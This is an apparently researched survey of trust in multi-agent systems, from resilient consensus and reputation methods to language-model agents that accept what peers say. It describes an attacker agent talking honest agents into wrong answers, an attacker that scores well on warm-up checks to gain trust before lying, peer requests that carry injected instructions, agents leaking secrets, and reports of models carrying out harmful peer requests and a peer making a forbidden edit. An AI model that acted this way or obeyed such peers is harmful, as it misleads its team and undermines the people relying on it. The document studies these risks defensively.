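The value of 1 affects the result even though every honest agent discards it. They discard it as the highest value in place of an honest 0.4, and most of them also discard the lowest value they receive, which is honest. If the sixth agent sends 0.4 instead, its message looks just like an honest one, and the honest agents do not discard it entirely. In both cases, the honest agents' values stay within their starting range, which limits the harm the sixth agent can do.

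Trimming also discards honest values that are unusual. This matters because the agents average their values to learn about rewards that differ from their own. Suppose a new traffic plan gives five controllers a reward of 0 but gridlocks the sixth controller's junction, giving it a reward of −6. The team's true average is −1, but the five discard the sixth controller's estimates and keep estimating the average at 0, as if the plan did no harm.

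#### How dense the links must be

An agent that discards values needs enough neighbours to have some left. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives values from r or more agents outside its group. Each agent discards at most 2H values, so in a (2H + 1)-robust network, an agent in at least one of the groups keeps at least one value from outside its group. This prevents the honest agents from splitting into groups that never receive each other's values.

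Even if every agent is linked to every other, (2H + 1)-robustness requires at least 4H + 1 agents. With 4H, we could divide them into two groups of 2H, and each agent would have only 2H neighbours outside its group. With 4H + 1, the smaller of any two groups has at most 2H members, so each of them has at least 2H + 1 neighbours outside it. Five fully linked agents can therefore withstand one faulty agent, and nine can withstand two. A ring cannot withstand any, because each agent has only two neighbours and may discard both.

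Under this condition, Figura and colleagues proved that the honest agents come to agree and that their policies end up near one that is locally best for the honest team. Their summary gives the limit as H faulty agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood, but the proof assumes at most H in the whole network. It also assumes that the faulty agents eventually stop changing how they act. Trimming restricts only what faulty agents can achieve through messages, so they can still get in the others' way through their actions.

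The guarantee is weaker than that of the original method, which has no such leftover error when every agent is honest. In the original method, the averaging weights do not depend on what the agents send. Trimming makes them depend on it, so some honest agents' rewards count more than others'. The possible error grows with the differences between honest agents' rewards and disappears if the rewards are all the same, though the agents then have much less need to average.

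#### Why trimming each number separately can fail

An agent's estimate usually consists of many numbers, and earlier methods trimmed each one separately. Figura and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one situation and −3, −2 and −1 in another. Each models the team's reward as a straight line, with one number for its starting height and another for its slope. The true average line has a height of 2 and a slope of −4, but a faulty agent keeps sending a height of 5 and a slope of −10. The honest agents trim both numbers, but their estimate for the first situation still rises above 3, more than any of them receives, because a height and a slope can each look acceptable even when they don't fit together.

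Agents can solve this by trimming a single number per neighbour. From each neighbour's message, an agent works out how far that neighbour's latest reward seems to have been from the neighbour's own estimate. In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 6, an agent that receives 0.1 knows that its neighbour started from 0 and moved a tenth of the way towards its reward, so the gap was 0.1/0.1 = 1. A faulty agent can propose only one gap, however many numbers it sends. The receiving agent trims the gaps, averages the rest and uses the result to update its own estimate.

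An agent that knows its neighbour's estimate and the gap can add them to find the neighbour's reward. This calculation is exact once the agents hold the same estimates. Agents share estimates instead of rewards partly to keep the rewards private, but the original method does not do this reliably.

Figura and colleagues tested the new rule on another 36-cell grid, with 10,000 training episodes. With no bad agent, the agents did almost equally well whether H was 0 or 1. Figura and colleagues then tried an agent that skipped the averaging step, one that always sent the same numbers, and one that deliberately tried to lower the others' rewards. In all three cases, the honest agents did badly when H was 0 and learned near-optimal policies when H was 1.

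These results are encouraging, but each test had at most one bad agent, the most that H = 1 allows. The agents also used neural networks, while the proof covers only linear estimates. Sarkar (2023), in *An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL*, added trimming directly to another version of Zhang and colleagues' method, but gave no convergence proof or experiments.

### Learning a trust score for each neighbour

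Agents can instead try to learn which neighbours to ignore. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested this on a simpler problem, in which agents on a square grid must agree on the value 1. Each reliable agent starts with 1 at least 70% of the time and with 0 otherwise. Unreliable agents always send 0.

Each reliable agent gives every neighbour a trust score of 1 or 0. In each round, it adopts a value chosen at random from its own and those sent by neighbours with a score of 1. It may then switch one score. All scores return to 1 at the start of every 30-round episode, so the agent has to learn which ones to switch.

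The agents use Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward each action will bring in each state. The state is the agent's current set of scores. An agent with four neighbours has 16 possible sets of scores and five possible actions, since it can switch any one score or leave them all unchanged. An agent receives a reward of 1 when it and all its neighbours hold the right value, and −1 otherwise.

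Fung and colleagues trained groups of 9 and 16 agents for 20,000 episodes, repeating each experiment 30 times. Between none and three quarters of the agents were unreliable. With the RLTC method, more of the reliable agents reached the right value than when they trusted everyone, a statistically significant improvement. RLTC also helped when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and it worked about as well on grids of up to 100 agents.

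But the agents were not very good at telling reliable neighbours from unreliable ones. They often distrusted reliable neighbours, and few pairs of reliable agents trusted each other. The reward may be partly responsible. As Fung and colleagues define it, an agent next to a neighbour that always sends 0 gets −1 whatever it does, so the reward gives no useful signal to the agents that most need to learn distrust.

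An agent could also do well on this test by trusting nobody, because it would keep its starting value, which is right in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the experiment. Fung and colleagues compared RLTC only with trusting everyone and with knowing in advance who was reliable. They didn't compare it with trusting nobody, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right neighbours and how much from listening less.

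RLTC also needs the right answer during training, because the reward depends on it. After training, the agent uses only the scores to decide which of them to switch. Unless it kept training, it would not respond if a reliable neighbour started sending false values. By the definition used here, its trust is conditional during training and becomes unconditional when training stops.

### Repeated evidence from outside the messages

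Some agents can get evidence about their neighbours beyond what those neighbours tell them. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of robots that communicate by radio. If one robot pretends to be several, the signals supposedly from different robots are suspiciously alike. If a robot lies about its position, its signals arrive from the wrong direction.

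In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022), an agent receives a noisy trust observation between 0 and 1 with every message. Observations of honest neighbours average more than 1/2 and those of malicious ones average less. The agent keeps a running total for each neighbour,

total = sum over all rounds of (observation − 1/2),

and trusts the neighbour as long as the total is not negative.

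In the simulations, observations of honest agents were spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.75, and those of malicious agents between 0.25 and 0.65. Three quarters of observations fall between 0.35 and 0.65, where both kinds are equally common, so an agent usually can't tell from a single observation whether a neighbour is honest. An agent that judged an honest neighbour on one observation would be wrong 37.5% of the time. The chance of error falls to about 1.5% after 25 observations and to less than one in 100,000 after 100.

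An agent may also need to know whether to trust agents that never send it anything, for example before passing information to them. It judges them by averaging the opinions of the neighbours it currently trusts. Akgün and colleagues proved that every honest agent eventually classifies all the others correctly. Their proof requires that information can pass between any two honest agents through honest agents alone, and that at least one honest agent directly observes each malicious one, but it does not require an honest majority. With 40 honest agents and 60 malicious ones that always gave the opposite of the truth about everyone, the last errors disappeared after about 58 rounds on average in randomly linked networks and 113 in rings.

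If no honest agent can observe a malicious agent, the honest agents may never detect it. In one test, two honest agents heard from a malicious agent, which vouched for an accomplice that neither of them could observe. They eventually stopped trusting the malicious agent, but by then both had accepted its opinion of the accomplice. After that, each kept hearing the same false opinion from the other, and neither had new evidence to correct it.

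#### Neighbours that misbehave only sometimes

A neighbour that attacks only occasionally can keep its total positive forever. Suppose observations of it average 0.3 when it attacks and 0.65 when it does not, the same as for an honest agent. If it attacks in one round out of five, its overall average is 0.58, which is above 1/2.

Aydın and colleagues therefore have an agent compare each neighbour with the one that currently has the highest total. It trusts neighbour j in round t if

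highest total − j's total ≤ ξ × (t + 1)^γ,

where ξ is a positive constant and γ is between 0.5 and 1. Random differences between two honest neighbours' totals grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The gap between an honest neighbour and an occasional attacker grows in proportion to the number of rounds itself. The allowance on the right grows at a rate in between, so in the long run it is wide enough for honest neighbours but too narrow for attackers.

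The simulations use ξ = 0.15 and γ = 0.7. After 100 observations, the allowance is about 3.8 and the attacker in the example is about 7 points behind an average honest neighbour, so the agent will usually exclude it. But the difference between two honest neighbours' totals has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the agent will also exclude some honest neighbours at this stage.

Early mistakes matter because averaging can preserve a false value after the agents have stopped accepting values from its source. The agents in these simulations therefore collected observations for 60 rounds before averaging. Ten honest agents then reached agreement in every trial, despite 15 malicious ones. Their shared value was further from the correct one when the malicious agents revealed themselves in 20% of rounds than when they did so in 80%.

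The method assumes that a neighbour's average observation stays the same. An attacker could behave well for the first 60 rounds, then attack once averaging begins, like sellers that build up a good record before they cheat. Aydın and colleagues leave attackers that choose their timing to later work.

### Checking whether neighbours keep to their plans

In *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025), agents judge how far to trust a neighbour from the forecasts it sends. Every round, each agent tells its neighbours what it expects its values to be over the next several rounds. The neighbours give it more weight if the new forecast is close to the previous one, and they also consider how consistent its forecasts have been since the start.

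In the simulations, 5 of 20 agents turned hostile for part of the run, sending random values or not moving. The others lost trust in them, and the group still reached agreement. But all the hostile agents eventually returned to normal, so these tests do not show what would happen if one stayed hostile.

Consistency is also a doubtful sign of honesty. Under the published formula, an agent that forecast the same false value in every round and kept to it would earn full trust. Renganathan and colleagues report that stubborn agents lost trust, perhaps because turning stubborn meant breaking their earlier forecasts. The convergence proof also assumes that any two agents give each other equal weight, which need not be true once one loses trust in the other.

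### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What agents need | Share of bad agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | A limit on the number of faulty agents, and dense links | Less than a quarter, even with every agent linked to every other |
| Learned trust scores | A training reward based on the right answer | Up to three quarters in tests, with no guarantee |
| Trust observations | Independent evidence that is right on average | A majority, if the honest agents stay connected |
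| Consistent forecasts | Neighbours that publish forecasts | A quarter in tests |

Trust observations give the strongest guarantees, but they depend on evidence that many software agents don't have. A radio signal can reveal a false position or a false identity, but it can't show whether a genuine robot is lying about its reward. Programs that communicate over the internet don't have the radio signal either. A buyer using TRAVOS could check a witness's report by dealing with the supplier, but a traffic controller can't similarly check what its neighbours imply about their rewards if those rewards are private. Designers could make checking possible by having agents reveal a random sample of their rewards to an auditor, though this would reduce their privacy.

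Where no such evidence exists, trimming is probably the safest choice, because it limits the damage without requiring agents to identify which neighbour is at fault. A designer could also trim from the start and exclude neighbours as evidence against them builds up. The trust observation and forecast methods have so far covered agents that average fixed starting values, not agents that keep learning from rewards. Using them in Zhang and colleagues' method would require a new convergence proof, since the weights would depend on the neighbours' behaviour.

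Newer learning methods still average neighbours' values without checking them. In COOPER, the 2026 method described earlier, an agent that ignored the training penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours could pull the others towards its own ratings, although they would also learn from their own dealings. Trimming would be easy to add to COOPER because the ratings are numbers. It is harder to apply to language-model agents, which exchange arguments and instructions that cannot be sorted from lowest to highest.

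## Language-model agents that accept what other agents say (2025 and 2026)

The software that runs a team of language-model agents pastes each neighbour's message into an agent's prompt, the text its model reads before replying, along with the task and often the agent's own earlier answer. The model must work out from this text what the neighbour means, whether the neighbour is right and whether to do what it asks. Unlike the agents in the averaging models, a language-model agent usually has no table of trust weights that its owner could inspect or change.

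Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol have standardised how agents format, address and deliver messages. *PCM* (2026) points out that they leave open whether the receiving agent should believe those messages. In its example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on an order. A adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the shop's server. B has only A's word for these claims. A might be lying, or following instructions that an attacker hid in something it read, or its model might have reported a failed step as a success. A's signature would confirm that A sent the message, but not that the claims in it are true.

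In many teams, agents accept each other's output without question. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the software is often designed with a basic level of trust between agents, without specifying how strong it is or how to withdraw it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that the models themselves rely too much on other agents' opinions, even when these contradict what the model knows, and make little use of another agent's past record. This is close to unconditional trust.

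Models may also comply too readily with other agents' requests. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that the models they tested carried out harmful requests from a peer agent that those models had refused from other sources.

Some newer models seem more careful. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents worked on impossible tasks, and some learned that a peer had made a forbidden edit. Neither Anthropic's Fable nor OpenAI's Sol followed the peer's example, and Fable often treated the news that a peer had gone unpunished as a trap. These results don't show that newer models would refuse the requests that the 2025 models granted, because Fable had only six or seven runs in each condition and hearing about a peer's misconduct differs from receiving a direct request.

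### Holding on to a first answer

When several agents discuss a question over many rounds, each one's answer can influence the others. DeGroot's averaging rule seems to describe such discussions poorly. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which interacting models did not reach the consensus the rule predicts.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, instead used a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people influence each other. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a pull towards the agent's first belief:

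new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs].

As in the averaging rule, α sets how strongly the agent keeps to its current belief. The new constant γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it keeps to its first belief. If γ is 0, this is the ordinary averaging rule. On a multiple-choice question, an agent's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each option, and the rule applies to each probability.

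Suppose an agent first gave an answer a probability of 0.9 and now gives it 0.6, while its neighbours give it 0.2 on average. With γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5, its new belief is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.

Without the pull towards its first belief, it would be 0.4.

A high α only slows the change in an agent's belief, which can still drift a little further every round, whereas attachment pulls it back towards the same point each time. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), beliefs settle if chains of links connect every agent to every other in both directions and at least one agent has some attachment. Each agent then holds a weighted average of everyone's first beliefs, though the average may differ from agent to agent.

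Trust is unconditional in this model, so an agent with a high γ resists a liar and an honest expert equally.

### One stubborn agent in a group of six

Abedini and colleagues consider an open system in which an attacker controls one agent. The attacker can tell that agent what to argue, but cannot change the links between agents or rewrite the other agents' instructions. The attacker's agent is stubborn, meaning it never changes its belief.

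If the honest agents have no attachment to their first beliefs, they all eventually adopt the attacker's belief, for the same reason that one agent could take over Zhang and colleagues' learning method by skipping the averaging step.

The attacker eventually succeeds however little the other agents trust it, but this may take a long time. Suppose all the agents are linked, α is 0.5 and the honest agents start in agreement. In ten rounds, the honest agents move 65% of the way to the attacker's belief if each gives it a weight of 0.2, but only 5% if each gives it a weight of 0.01.

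If the honest agents have some attachment, they stop before they reach the attacker's belief. Once an agent's belief has stopped changing, its new belief equals its current one, and the formula rearranges to

final belief = (1 − ψ) × first belief + ψ × weighted average of neighbours' final beliefs,

where

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α].

The constant ψ is the agent's susceptibility to its neighbours. For example, if γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2, ψ is 1/2.

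In an example network of six agents, five are honest, have a susceptibility of 0.5 and start with a belief of 0 in some false answer. The sixth is an attacker that always holds a belief of 1 in that answer. How far the attacker moves the group depends on its position in the network.

If the attacker is the hub of a star, the other five agents hear only from it. Each settles at a belief of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the average across all six is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6 = 0.58.

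If all six are linked and give equal weight to each of their neighbours, an honest agent gives 1/5 to the attacker and 4/5 to the other honest agents. They all settle at the same belief, x, so

x = 0.5 × (1/5 + 4/5 × x),

which gives x = 1/6. The average over all six agents is 0.31.

If the attacker is one of the outer agents of a star, only the hub hears it. The hub settles at a belief h, and the four honest outer agents, which hear only the hub, settle at half of h. So

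h = 0.5 × (1/5 + 4/5 × h/2),

which gives h = 1/8. The average is 0.23.

Abedini and colleagues call this average the attacker's share of the outcome. It includes the attacker's own belief, so it would be 1/6, or 0.17, even if every other agent ignored the attacker. The differences are clearer among the five honest agents alone, whose average belief in the false answer is 0.5 when the attacker is the hub, 0.17 when all the agents are linked to one another and 0.075 when the attacker is an outer agent.

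With these settings, an attacker at the hub already determines more than half of the outcome. If all agents were linked, the attacker would need a weight above 2/3 from each honest agent to pass half. An attacker in an outer position could not reach half even if the hub listened to no other agent.

If agents give all their neighbours equal weight, adding honest agents pushes the attacker's share towards zero as the group grows, unless the attacker is the hub, in which case its share stays at 0.5. But a persuasive attacker may keep the same weight however many others are speaking. If that weight is always 0.2, the attacker's share in a large, fully linked group falls only to 0.17.

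### Misleading agents that started with the right answer

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on 200 multiple-choice questions, half requiring common sense and half asking which software tool suited a request. Each agent first answered alone and gave a probability for each option. It then revised its answer over ten rounds, after reading its neighbours' answers and reasoning. The attacker was instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view.

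In one discussion, a user wanted to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account. All five honest agents first chose the right tool, SMS_v2. The attacker, an outer agent in a star network, argued that the obvious name was a distraction and that the real messaging tool was petFood. The agent at the hub accepted this in the first round, and the other four did in the second. All five still preferred petFood after ten rounds.

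Abedini and colleagues measured the damage on questions that every honest agent answered correctly after a discussion without an attacker. With an attacker present, honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one in an average of 65% of cases when the attacker was the hub of a star, 33% when all the agents were linked and 24% when the attacker was an outer agent.

The close match between these numbers and the calculated shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 is largely a coincidence. The calculation assumed a value for susceptibility and measured an average belief that included the attacker's own, whereas the experiment counted honest agents that switched answers. The tests support the predicted order, with the hub the most dangerous position and the outer position the least.

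The averages also overstate the risk for agents with ordinary instructions. In half the runs, the honest agents' instructions described them as extremely agreeable and told them to value other agents' views above their own judgement and change their beliefs in most rounds. When the honest agents were only moderately agreeable and moderately persuasive, the three figures fell to about 43%, 21% and 15%, which are still high for agents that knew the right answer. Models also differed greatly. With these moderate instructions and a hub attacker, Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model tested, switched about 82% of its answers from right to wrong, compared with about 16% for GPT-OSS-120B.

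The effect of agreeableness on how easily agents were misled depended on how they were connected. In a star network with the attacker at the hub, GPT-5 mini agents gave up the right answer in about 83% of cases when extremely agreeable and 47% when moderately agreeable. When all the agents were linked, the rates were about 3% and 16%. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. A likely reason is that extremely agreeable agents adopt the answer most of their neighbours give. Most neighbours are honest in a fully linked group, but an outer agent in a star hears only from the hub.

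This fits poorly with the theory, in which a lower γ or α always makes an agent easier to capture. Some models may respond strongly to a majority, whereas under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule a neighbour's weight does not depend on whether the others agree with it.

### How well the formula fits

The agents never see the Friedkin-Johnsen formula. Abedini and colleagues chose its constants afterwards to match the beliefs the agents had reported. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that predicts no better than the average does. R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the model and the set of questions. When they fitted the formula to the answers up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97.

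These scores may overstate the formula's accuracy, because beliefs often change little between rounds, and a formula that repeated the previous round's beliefs could also score well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used a harder test, scoring only the changes between rounds. Three agents in a ring discussed which disease best explained a set of symptoms, with each agent reading one neighbour's answer. Across three models, the Friedkin-Johnsen formula had an average R² of 0.30 to 0.37 on the discussions used to fit it, but 0.04 to 0.12 on new ones.

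The comparison is not quite fair to Abedini and colleagues, since these groups contained no attacker. An agent that argues relentlessly for one answer probably produces larger and more regular changes, which are easier to predict. But Pokharel and Dantu also found that in some discussions, agents became more confident in the right answer than any of them had been at the start, which cannot happen under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The rule keeps every belief within the range of the group's initial beliefs, so if three agents start by assigning probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to the right answer, none can exceed 0.7.

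Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a model in which each agent has a hidden belief that may differ from its first answer and continues to influence the agent. Adding the hidden belief raised the average R² on new discussions from about 0.05 to 0.44 for Llama-3.1-70B. It made little difference for Qwen3-32B, and for gpt-oss-20b the predictions became worse than guessing the average change.

Probine and colleagues found something similar in discussions of contested topics. They predicted the group's average opinion with up to 88% less error when they included a pull towards an opinion that depends on the language model and the topic, not on the agent's starting opinion. Agents that run on the same model are presumably pulled towards the same opinion. That would help them resist an attacker when that opinion is right, but adding more copies of the model would not correct a mistake they all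 share.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) builds on the Friedkin-Johnsen result by treating a team's answer as a weighted mixture of its members' first answers. This approximation is useful when agents mainly persuade each other, but it would miss any answer they reach only by reasoning together.

The evidence supports using the formula to compare networks and positions within them, but gives much weaker support for using it to predict how a particular discussion will go or for relying on an exact threshold below which an attacker cannot win.

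### Making agents harder to persuade

Abedini and colleagues tried the three ways to protect a group that follow from the formula: adding honest agents, making them less susceptible, and reducing their trust in the attacker.

Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally reduced the harm, but helped least when the attacker was the hub. A larger group also costs more to run. The honest agents generally did better when their instructions made them less agreeable or more persuasive, although this helped Ministral-3-14B only slightly.

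Some attachment to first beliefs also protects a group in which nobody lies. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models slightly distort beliefs when they put them into words and read them back, and that each model does so in its own way. If every message made a belief seem two percentage points lower than it is, agents that adopted their neighbours' average would drop two points per round, or 20 points in ten rounds. Agents with a susceptibility of 0.5 would never drop more than two points in total. In the study, groups of agents that only averaged drifted to a confident but wrong consensus, while attachment to first beliefs counteracted much of the distortion.

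But an agent that clings to its first belief also ignores good corrections. If it is honest but mistaken, its stubbornness gives it more influence over the others, just as an attacker's does. Making every agent stubborn would also defeat the purpose of having them discuss the question. Reducing trust only in the attacker avoids these problems but requires finding out which agent that is.

### Scoring agents on questions with known answers

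Abedini and colleagues' defence bases trust on an agent's past accuracy. A central owner asks the agents questions to which it already knows the answers. It gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1 and adds the score to the agent's messages. Receiving agents are instructed to rank their neighbours by score and follow the highest-ranked one, even when the majority disagrees.

In the simplest version, the agents answer ten warm-up questions before the discussions begin. An agent's score is the square of the proportion it gets right, so an agent with eight right answers gets 0.8², or 0.64. The score then stays fixed, so an agent's later conduct doesn't affect how much the others trust it. The same is true of agents in RLTC, the method for learning trust scores, once their training has stopped.

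Another version starts every agent at 0.5 and checks a random fifth of the questions during the discussions themselves. The agent's first answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After each check, the owner calculates

smoothed error = 0.8 × previous smoothed error + 0.2 × (result − trust),

new trust = trust + 0.4 × smoothed error,

and keeps the score between 0 and 1. The smoothing stops a single unlucky answer from changing the score much. A third version combines the warm-up with these later checks.

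The table shows the share of initially correct answers that the attacker turned into wrong ones, averaged over the three network positions and both sets of questions. The honest agents had moderate instructions.

| | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Later checks only | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
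| Warm-up only | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Warm-up only, attacker behaves well in it | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Warm-up and later checks, attacker behaves well in warm-up | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The warm-up worked very well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly did far more harm than it could have with no defence. For GPT-OSS-120B, the proportion of right answers lost rose from 0.09 to 0.95. Building a good record and then cheating is a familiar trick, but here the defence also helped the attacker. GPT-OSS-120B agents usually rejected the attacker's arguments when they judged them for themselves. With the defence, they were instructed to follow the agent with the highest score, which could now be the attacker.

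Later checks undid much of this damage and lowered the figure for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.15. But for three of the five models, the group still did worse against this attacker with the combined defence than with none.

Part of the reason may be that a good score falls slowly. Suppose an attacker starts with a perfect score of 1 and then gets every checked question wrong. Its score falls to 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42 over the next four checks. An honest agent that got eight of the ten warm-up questions right starts at 0.64, so the attacker outranks it until at least the third check. With one question in five checked, the third check is likely to come after about 15 questions. An owner could lower scores faster, but would risk punishing honest agents for ordinary mistakes.

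Abedini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, which they describe as the worst case. An attacker without this knowledge could behave well for a while and hope that the warm-up had ended, but it would risk losing its score.

The defence also needs a central owner who knows some of the right answers. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the open system they began with, in which no single party is in charge. Even a company that owns all its agents may not know the right answers for the decisions that matter most. An agent could answer every general knowledge question correctly and lie only about which supplier to use. Abedini and colleagues raise the possibility of an attacker that targets particular decisions but do not test it.

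### Telling a trusted agent too much

Xu and colleagues studied a different risk, that an agent that trusts another may share more information than the other needs. For example, when a project manager's agent asks for the team's payroll costs, the agent holding the records might reply with everyone's names and salaries instead of just the total.

Xu and colleagues tested this in 19 invented scenarios, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. One agent held private information, such as a password, and another asked for help or for the information itself. They set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges. The exposure rate is the proportion of exchanges in which the first agent revealed more than the task required. The table shows the rates for four models running on the same software.

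| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that trust makes agents better at working together but also more likely to leak information, which they call the "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox". Their experiment gives only limited support for either conclusion.

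Part of the rise in exposure comes from the experiment's design. Xu and colleagues told an agent how much to trust the other, and they also used the trust level to set how strict the check on disclosures was and how much detail the agent included in its replies. At high trust, the check was looser and the replies could include individual records, so exposure would probably have risen even if the stated trust had not affected the model. To separate the two effects, they could have changed the stated trust while keeping the check and the level of detail the same.

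The agents also had no evidence on which to base their trust. The scenarios just state it, for example by saying that the agent trusts an employee "very much" or not "at all". So the experiment tests how a model responds to a label and a looser check, rather than what happens when an agent comes to trust another that has behaved well.

Some of the disclosures might have been sensible. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire, the manager cannot move all the gold alone, and an employee needs the password to get in and help. Under the strictest version of the measure, revealing any sensitive information counts as exposure, so giving a trusted employee the password would count against the manager's agent even if it saved the gold. DeepSeek's exposure in this scenario rose from 0 at low trust to 1 at medium and high trust, which may be reasonable.

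The evidence that trust improves cooperation is even weaker. Xu and colleagues report that Llama's success rate rose to 0.71 at high trust, from 0.22 and 0.05 at lower levels. These figures are the same as its exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success shows exposure. In many of the scenarios, the second agent's aim is to obtain the secret, so its success and the first agent's leak could be the same event. An independent measure would record whether the agents finished the job, such as calculating the payroll budget, separately from what they disclosed.

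The individual results are also uncertain, because the 1,488 exchanges cover so many combinations of scenario, model, software and trust level that each combination has only about four. The average exposure rate rises with trust, but the rate falls in some scenarios. When DeepSeek ran on different software, AutoGen, its exposure rate in one company scenario fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at high trust. Its average rate at low trust was 0.38 on AutoGen, compared with 0.12 on the software used for the table, so a designer could triple the leaks by changing only the software.

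Exposure also varied with the type of request. It averaged 0.41 in scenarios with urgent or unexpected requests and 0.20 when the second agent pretended to pass on a superior's orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the impersonation was easier to recognise as an attack. If so, an attacker might do better to invent a plausible emergency than to claim authority.

Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. One divides a secret among several agents, so that a minimum number of them must contribute to reconstruct it. At high trust, this reduced exposure from 0.50 to 0.39 for DeepSeek and from 0.71 to 0.38 for Llama. At low trust, exposure rose, from 0.12 to 0.21 for DeepSeek, because the measure counted some of the extra messages between agents as slight leaks. The other adds a guardian agent that checks replies before they go out. It reduced exposure at high trust to 0.40 for DeepSeek and 0.36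 for Llama.

Both defences still let information through in more than a third of high-trust exchanges. A safer design would not let an agent's trust in another decide what it can disclose. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) accordingly separates permission to send a message from permission to approve or carry out an action.

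## Reputation among language-model agents (2025 and 2026)

Xu and colleagues told their agents how far to trust each other. In an open system, an agent would have to work this out from how the others behave, remember it and act on it. Language models have an advantage here over earlier simulated agents because they can describe a neighbour's conduct in words and understand another agent's description. Knowing which neighbour cheats only helps an agent that can respond, such as by refusing to deal with that neighbour again.

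### Gossip and the freedom to leave

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, which lets language-model agents in multi-agent systems (MASs) keep and share reputations. After dealing with another agent, an agent writes a short assessment of it, for example that James is "too self-centered", and adds a score between −1 and 1. It also records the setting and the other agent's role, so the same agent can have a good reputation as an investor and a bad one as a borrower. Each agent also assesses itself, based on how it thinks others see it.

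In RepuNet, an agent that is pleased or annoyed with a partner can gossip about it to a third agent, which then revises its own assessment of the partner. After each interaction, the agent decides whether to keep the partner as a neighbour. Gossip can also lead a listener to drop a neighbour, but not to take on one it has never met. The language model makes each of these decisions in response to a written prompt, without a formula.

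Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Some agents cared about the group's welfare and others about their own. They played three games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector whose partner cooperates
- a voluntary energy-saving programme, which benefits everyone but inconveniences those who join
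- an investment game, in which a trustee promises a split, the investor's money doubles, and the trustee then keeps or breaks its promise

The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
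| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation depended heavily on the agents' own assessments, while gossip raised it by at most four percentage points. By contrast, cooperation in COOPER, the learning method described earlier, fell considerably without gossip. Gossip probably mattered less here partly because agents in a group of 20 soon meet most of the others and can judge for themselves. In the energy game, gossip also seldom warned anyone about a free rider, because about 90% of it was positive.

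Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. The experiment doesn't establish whether this isolation improved agents' behaviour, because Ren and colleagues had no condition in which agents kept reputations but had to stay with the same partners. RepuNet also prompts each agent to consider how others see it, and that alone might improve its behaviour.

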